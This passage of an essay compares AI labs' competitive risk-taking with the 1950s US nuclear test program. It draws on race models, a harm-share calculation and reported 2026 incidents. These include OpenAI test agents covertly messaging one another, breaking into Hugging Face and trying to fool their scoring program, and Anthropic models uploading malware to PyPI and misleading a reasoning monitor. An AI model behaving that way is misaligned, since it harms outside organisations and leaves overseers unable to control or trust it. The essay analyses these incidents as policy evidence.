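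Two recent models support openness more strongly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed. Each may hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to cheat. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers AI companies that publish every advance immediately. None can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late and keep some work private. The 1963 test ban had a similar advantage, since neither superpower could secretly carry out a long series of open-air tests.

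### Desperate laggards and deterrent risks

A larger lead always makes the race safer in the Armstrong model, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it can make the race more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds and decide in each round whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A laggard with strong enmity and a reasonably effective early version may use it despite the risk, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up and takes no risk.

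*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the prediction about laggards. People playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier moves, not only on their own appetite for risk. However, the game did not include any harm to bystanders.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. At an enmity of 0.3, if each use had less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states always used the most powerful version available. Above about 20 percent, both waited, and if the laggard caught up, they used only a safer version. A modest safety improvement could therefore lead both states to stop waiting.

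Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that danger can produce restraint. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms risk a disaster only when their technology gets ahead of it. The hazard is the rate at which disaster then strikes. In one example, safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the hazard is below 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer stable if it is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

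*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes competition between states over superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma of this kind. Each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Restraint is harder with many competitors. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out, so the firm might as well try to win.

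Competition can also make firms too slow, because a firm may delay a product to learn from its rivals' experiments (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*). The AEC had little opportunity to do this because the Soviet Union kept its test results secret.

### When someone else suffers the harm

In these models, competitors limit the risks they take because they fear a disaster. In the Armstrong model, a disaster also deprives the winner of its prize. Neither reason for restraint applied to the Harry test in 1953. The AEC commissioners were in Washington while fallout came down on St. George, and the AEC still got its test data.

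Stafford and colleagues consider disasters that mainly harm the state responsible. They mention that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the military rushed new aircraft into service. But they treat the state as a single player that suffers everything its citizens suffer, even though the officials who approve a risk are rarely the people exposed to it.

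The missing factor is *b*, the share of the harm that the decider bears, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In a hypothetical case, a purely self-interested decider is so far ahead that no rival can catch up. A precaution would remove a 20 percent chance of a harm of 100 but would impose a burden of 5 in time, money or bad publicity.

| Share borne, *b* | Expected harm to the decider | Cost of the precaution | Decision |
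|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | Take it |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Take it |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Skip it |

The decider with a *b* of 0.1 skips the precaution even though it has no rival. It behaves exactly like someone who counts other people's harm at a tenth of its value, which is a *w* of 0.1 in the earlier inequality.

A small *b* does not always mean a small *w*, however, because officials can care about harm that they do not suffer. If they give other people's harm a weight of *a*, their total weight is

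*w* = *b* + *a*(1 − *b*)

With *b* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.5, *w* is 0.55, so the expected harm counts as 11 and the official takes the precaution. If *a* is 1, *w* is also 1, however little the official personally stands to lose. A small share is therefore a reason to suspect underweighting, but it doesn't prove it.

The share also depends on the type of harm. The AEC would have borne part of the consequences of spoiling Kodak's film or burning people's eyes in the Marshall Islands, but almost none of the consequences of causing an untraceable cancer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Compensation raises *b* only if decision-makers expect to pay it, and RECA came decades too late to create that expectation.

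At the other extreme, the physicist Edward Teller feared in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, including the physicists' own lives. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations, and the physicists showed that the disaster was very unlikely. Nobody made a comparable effort to estimate thyroid doses before the Nevada tests. The physicists would have had good reason to check even if they had cared only about themselves, though the size of the possible disaster was also a reason.

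### A small share in a close race

A small *b* also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm from losing control, *C*, to exceed the value of winning, which they set at 1.

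Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty. A state should pause when *C* is at least 1.6 if its rival pauses, and only when *C* is at least 8.9 if its rival races. The formulas assume that each state counts the full harm. If the leaders who decide bear only a share *b* of it, *C* becomes *b* × *C*. The next table applies this to a catastrophe whose harm to each country is ten times the value of winning.

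| Share borne, *b* | Cost to the leaders | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Pause | Pause |
| 0.5 | 5 | Pause | Race |
| 0.1 | 1 | Race | Race |

Leaders who bear all the harm from a catastrophe stop racing regardless of what the rival does. Leaders who bear half of it need to trust the rival in order to stop, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Leaders who bear a tenth keep racing even with perfect trust, because each side would take advantage of the other's pause. The catastrophe is equally bad for the two countries in every row.

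Emery-Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to types of government. They assume that disasters harm democracies more than autocracies, and conclude that races between democracies are safer. The nuclear record partly supports this, since the AEC had more to fear from public anger than Soviet officials did and set stricter limits for civilians. But the model also predicts that a democracy will take less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

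Gan tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of ignoring harm to others. In Gan's main example, three AI companies race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference, and each company's disregard for harm to the others accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent, competition accounts for only 44 percent.

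These percentages illustrate the method and are not estimates for real companies. Gan assumed how fast the companies race and then set the strength of competition to match, so this assumption partly determines how much competition explains. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the three companies. Nearly all the people harmed by fallout in Nevada and Kazakhstan were outsiders in this sense.

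## How far does the nuclear record carry over to companies racing to build AI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had chosen the safeguards and was responsible for watching the test, while Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The AEC had similar control over its tests in Nevada, so the nuclear record is a useful guide to the failures this arrangement allows. It is less useful for understanding what happens afterward, because people can take AI companies to court and much about this incident became public within weeks.

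### Earlier comparisons

Few writers seem to have compared AI developers with the officials who exposed soldiers and downwinders to radiation. Senator Edward Markey came close in his 2023 Scientific American article, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He wrote that uranium mining and atmospheric testing had caused cancer among New Mexicans, Marshall Islanders and members of the Navajo Nation, and warned against a similar race to deploy untested AI. He cited the cancers as a reason to regulate AI companies but did not ask why officials had accepted the risk.

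Most writers draw on parts of nuclear history other than test exposure. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the buildup of nuclear arsenals to argue that competitors may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat.

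*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Nielsen worries mainly about dangers that even excellent scientists fail to foresee. In the earlier inequality, failing to foresee a danger is a mistake about *p*, the probability of harm, whereas the downwinders' case is more about *w*, the weight that officials gave to harm they could have foreseen.

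In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they found the comparison "informative and incomplete". They said that governments developed nuclear weapons while private companies lead AI research, and that the effects of nuclear weapons are much better understood than those of AI. They added that the US government oversaw the safeguards in the nuclear program, whereas government has limited influence over AI today. This last contrast is weaker for the Nevada tests, because the agency that oversaw the safeguards also wanted to test.

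### The break-ins of 2026

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software packages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

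About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their written reasoning shows they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. They were preparing for a check on their methods that OpenAI had apparently never put in place.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED.

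Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had similar problems. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

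In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. In September it corrected this account, saying it now believed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

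Anthropic's staff intended the exercises to run without internet access, and the company thinks this would have prevented all four incidents. It therefore failed at a routine precaution, much as the Army did when it sent men into the Nevada trenches without film badges. Checking a network connection is harder than issuing a badge, but it takes far less time than the 60 to 90 days Strauss estimated for moving two bombs to the Pacific. Staff may have been hurrying to keep up with rivals, but people also skip routine checks when they have no rival.

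### Who gets hurt, and who pays?

Hugging Face's position was more like Kodak's in 1951 than that of a family in St. George. Kodak could prove its losses, so the AEC took its threat to sue seriously. Hugging Face likewise noticed the damage itself and could show where it came from. Other victims of a break-in may never find out. If an agent copies a database of medical records, for example, thousands of patients may face a small risk of fraud that none of them could trace to a particular test. If AI companies respond to incentives as the AEC did, they will take more care to avoid harm that victims can trace to them than harm that victims can't.

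California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

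These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI replied that it was working to prevent such behavior and that the case was about a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents partly support that reply. But if every lab has the problem, each has reason to expect it, which helps California's argument that the harm was foreseeable.

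OpenAI faces more legal risk than the AEC did. The downwinders lost *Allen* because the government was immune, whereas a private company has no such general immunity. California is also suing under its public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, so it can ask a judge to stop a danger without first identifying someone it has made ill. The state is seeking civil penalties too, and OpenAI would probably have to pay them while many of the people who ran its tests still worked there. By contrast, the downwinders' compensation was paid by governments that took office decades after the nuclear tests.

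The worst AI accidents could also harm the people who cause them. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator access. In the worst case, a much more capable AI that escaped human control could kill everyone, including its developers, whereas fallout in Utah posed no such danger to AEC commissioners in Washington.

Sharing a risk does not guarantee caution, however. The volunteer officers at Desert Rock chose their own trenches and still received a dose that gave each of them about a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer. Suppose an AI developer knowingly accepted a 2 percent chance of death for a technology that might bring enormous benefits. If the same accident would kill everyone, the expected toll would be 160 million deaths, and the developer would be making that choice for eight billion people. Many of those people might refuse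 the risk, even though the developer had given full weight to his own life.

### Who sets the limits, and who can waive them?

AI developers largely write their own safety rules, as the AEC did, though state laws now impose some duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would go beyond California and New York law by requiring developers to publish regular reports on the risks they pose and to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted the federal government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An outside body that could block a model would have the kind of power that the Navy's medical bureau had in 1952 and Shields Warren lacked.

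The AEC was harder to sue because it had given its staff few specific safety duties. OpenAI, by contrast, published assurances about its safeguards, and California is now suing the company, arguing that those assurances misled the public. Other developers may respond to the lawsuit by keeping their promises, or by making fewer and vaguer ones. A law requiring specific safeguards would remove the second option.

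Some developers have also said that they might relax their safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed for this if another developer was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. Companies revise these policies often, so the clauses show how the two developers reasoned at the time but may no longer apply.

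Nuclear officials reasoned similarly. The historian Alex Wellerstein told National Geographic that Cold War leaders thought not testing while the Soviet Union built up its arsenal would do more harm than testing. The AI clauses are better than the AEC's practice in one respect, because the companies published them in advance, whereas Los Alamos asked in 1951 for "official but unpublicized" permission to exceed a radiation limit. But even when the clauses are public, if every developer may move toward the standard of its least careful rival, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

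Companies also suspend safeguards during tests. Anthropic's models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, which the company describes as standard for such exercises. This is reasonable, since a filter would hide what the model can do. The Army moved troops closer to the explosions for a similar reason, because soldiers learned little from seven miles away. In both cases, relaxing a safeguard left people more dependent on the remaining precautions, such as wind forecasts in Nevada and isolation from the internet in the AI tests.

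In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers are using talk of an arms race to justify discarding safety standards that the Cold War produced. They point to Chauncey Starr as a model. Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk, thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

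The AEC held its weapons tests to a much looser standard. Agency experts set the civilian limit at 3.9 R, and the people living under it had no vote on it. If a million people had been exposed at that limit for one year, about 3,100 would eventually have died as a result, or 31 times Starr's figure. Few people received that much, and the AEC did not have the later risk estimate used here. Still, the Cold War left two very different precedents, and the one from weapons testing supports Khlaaf and Myers West's warning better than it supports their view that the period's standards were sound.

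### Who measures, and who may speak?

A radiation monitor in St. George could read 0.32 R an hour on a meter, but AI developers have no instrument that reliably shows how a model will behave. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models would act so recklessly. The company also tried out a new monitoring system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The system would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated.

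Anthropic had difficulty even finding the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three. That search missed some relevant transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because models may behave differently outside a simulation.

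Ignorance is therefore a better excuse for AI developers than it was for the AEC by 1958, when the agency could have measured iodine in milk with existing methods. But it does not excuse developers for failing to monitor their agents. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on the company's own systems, and METR could read them afterward. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

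Both companies brought in METR, on different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | METR published its report in August 2026 | METR had signed an agreement by September 2026 |
| Time allowed | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
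| Confidential information | OpenAI could remove it from the published report | Employees may share it with METR |

OpenAI's terms left out its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem and the later attack on its systems. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI had also twice invited the investigators back and given them more data when they pointed out gaps.

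METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting them in. They acknowledged that this had affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations. According to The Decoder, METR wants to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data in future investigations.

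Outsiders still learned far more in six weeks than downwinders learned from the AEC in years. OpenAI and two research organizations published reports on August 26, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything. A group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and Alabama opened an investigation. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. St. George residents had no state official who could subpoena the AEC and expect an answer.

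AI companies' employees have also spoken more freely than weapons scientists could. In the 1950s, scientists who warned about fallout risked looking disloyal. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But the signers were discussing general policy, which is safer for an employee than publishing details of an accident the company would rather keep private.

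### If governments treat AI as a weapon

Much of this openness depends on AI being a commercial product. If the government classified advanced AI research as it classified bomb design, METR might be unable to publish a report like the one on Hugging Face, and employees might need official permission to describe an accident. Under nuclear secrecy, the AEC could still warn people it trusted, such as film industry experts with security clearances, but dairy farmers got much less warning.

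People harmed by AI might also lose their right to sue. Private contractors did much of the work at the nuclear tests, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that made the federal government the only party people could sue over that work. After the *Allen* ruling three years later, downwinders had nobody left to sue. Congress would have to pass a new law to give AI companies the same protection, but a company working under government orders would have a stronger case for it than one selling a chatbot.

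The third danger is that one agency would again both promote a technology and regulate it. The National Interest (2025) argued for something close to this, praising the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model for AI and calling for clear, central regulation that would encourage commercial development and keep the United States ahead of its rival. Clear rules would help companies and the public, but the 1954 act told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* calls "a difficult goal to achieve". Congress separated the two jobs when it abolished the AEC twenty years later.

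People already invoke the AI race in debates over radiation safety. AI companies want electricity from new nuclear plants, and the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the companies' claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider established rules, including the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose. It also says that the government has used national security and the AI race to justify making regulators less independent. The pressure has not fully succeeded, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the proportional model in its proposed rule of July 2026.

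Khlaaf and Myers West reject the comparison to weapons because, they argue, AI is a tool for automating tasks and supporting decisions, not a weapon. That is true of most AI, but it is less reassuring about agents that can break into other companies' systems on their own.

A serious counterargument is that governments can sign treaties that bind their rivals, and companies cannot. The 1963 test ban ended American and Soviet open-air testing after years of pressure from scientists and residents had failed to. Even in the rush of October 1958, General Starbird canceled the last test because talks with the Soviet Union were about to start. An AI company that stops on its own has no such assurance about its competitors. OpenAI made a similar point when it supported "Pacing the Frontier". In a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*,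 it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The test ban worked partly because a large open-air explosion is hard to hide. Training an AI model produces no fallout, so an agreement to slow down would need another way to check compliance, such as inspections of the data centers used for training. Anthropic accordingly supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach".

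A government can slow AI development without running it. It could require companies to stop work and let inspectors in while leaving the rules on ownership, lawsuits and publication unchanged. The AEC's record is strong evidence against letting one agency both run a project and set its safety rules, but much weaker evidence against letting a separate agency halt the project.

### Is rivalry to blame this time?

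The two organizations behaved quite differently after their accidents. Sixteen days after the Harry test, the AEC finished its series with the most powerful bomb it had yet exploded in Nevada. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and in August the company said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. If it did slow down, it gave up time while racing other companies.

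OpenAI's slowdown does not settle whether rivalry leads AI developers to accept too much risk, because it followed a public and embarrassing accident with an identifiable victim. The AEC also accepted a delay of months to protect Marshall Islanders' eyes, but it took much less care over cancers that nobody could trace. No company in the 2026 incidents had to choose between a delay and small harms scattered among people who would never know the cause.

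It is also unclear whether either company underweighted harm to outsiders, that is, counted it for less than its own standards required. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If true, that would be evidence of underweighting, especially if managers had also estimated the danger beforehand and set it aside to save time. A misconfigured network or a missed alert could equally be a mistake by people who cared about the harm.

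The lawsuit may produce better evidence, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and risk estimates. The downwinders waited until 1979, 26 years after the Harry test, to see many of the AEC's files.
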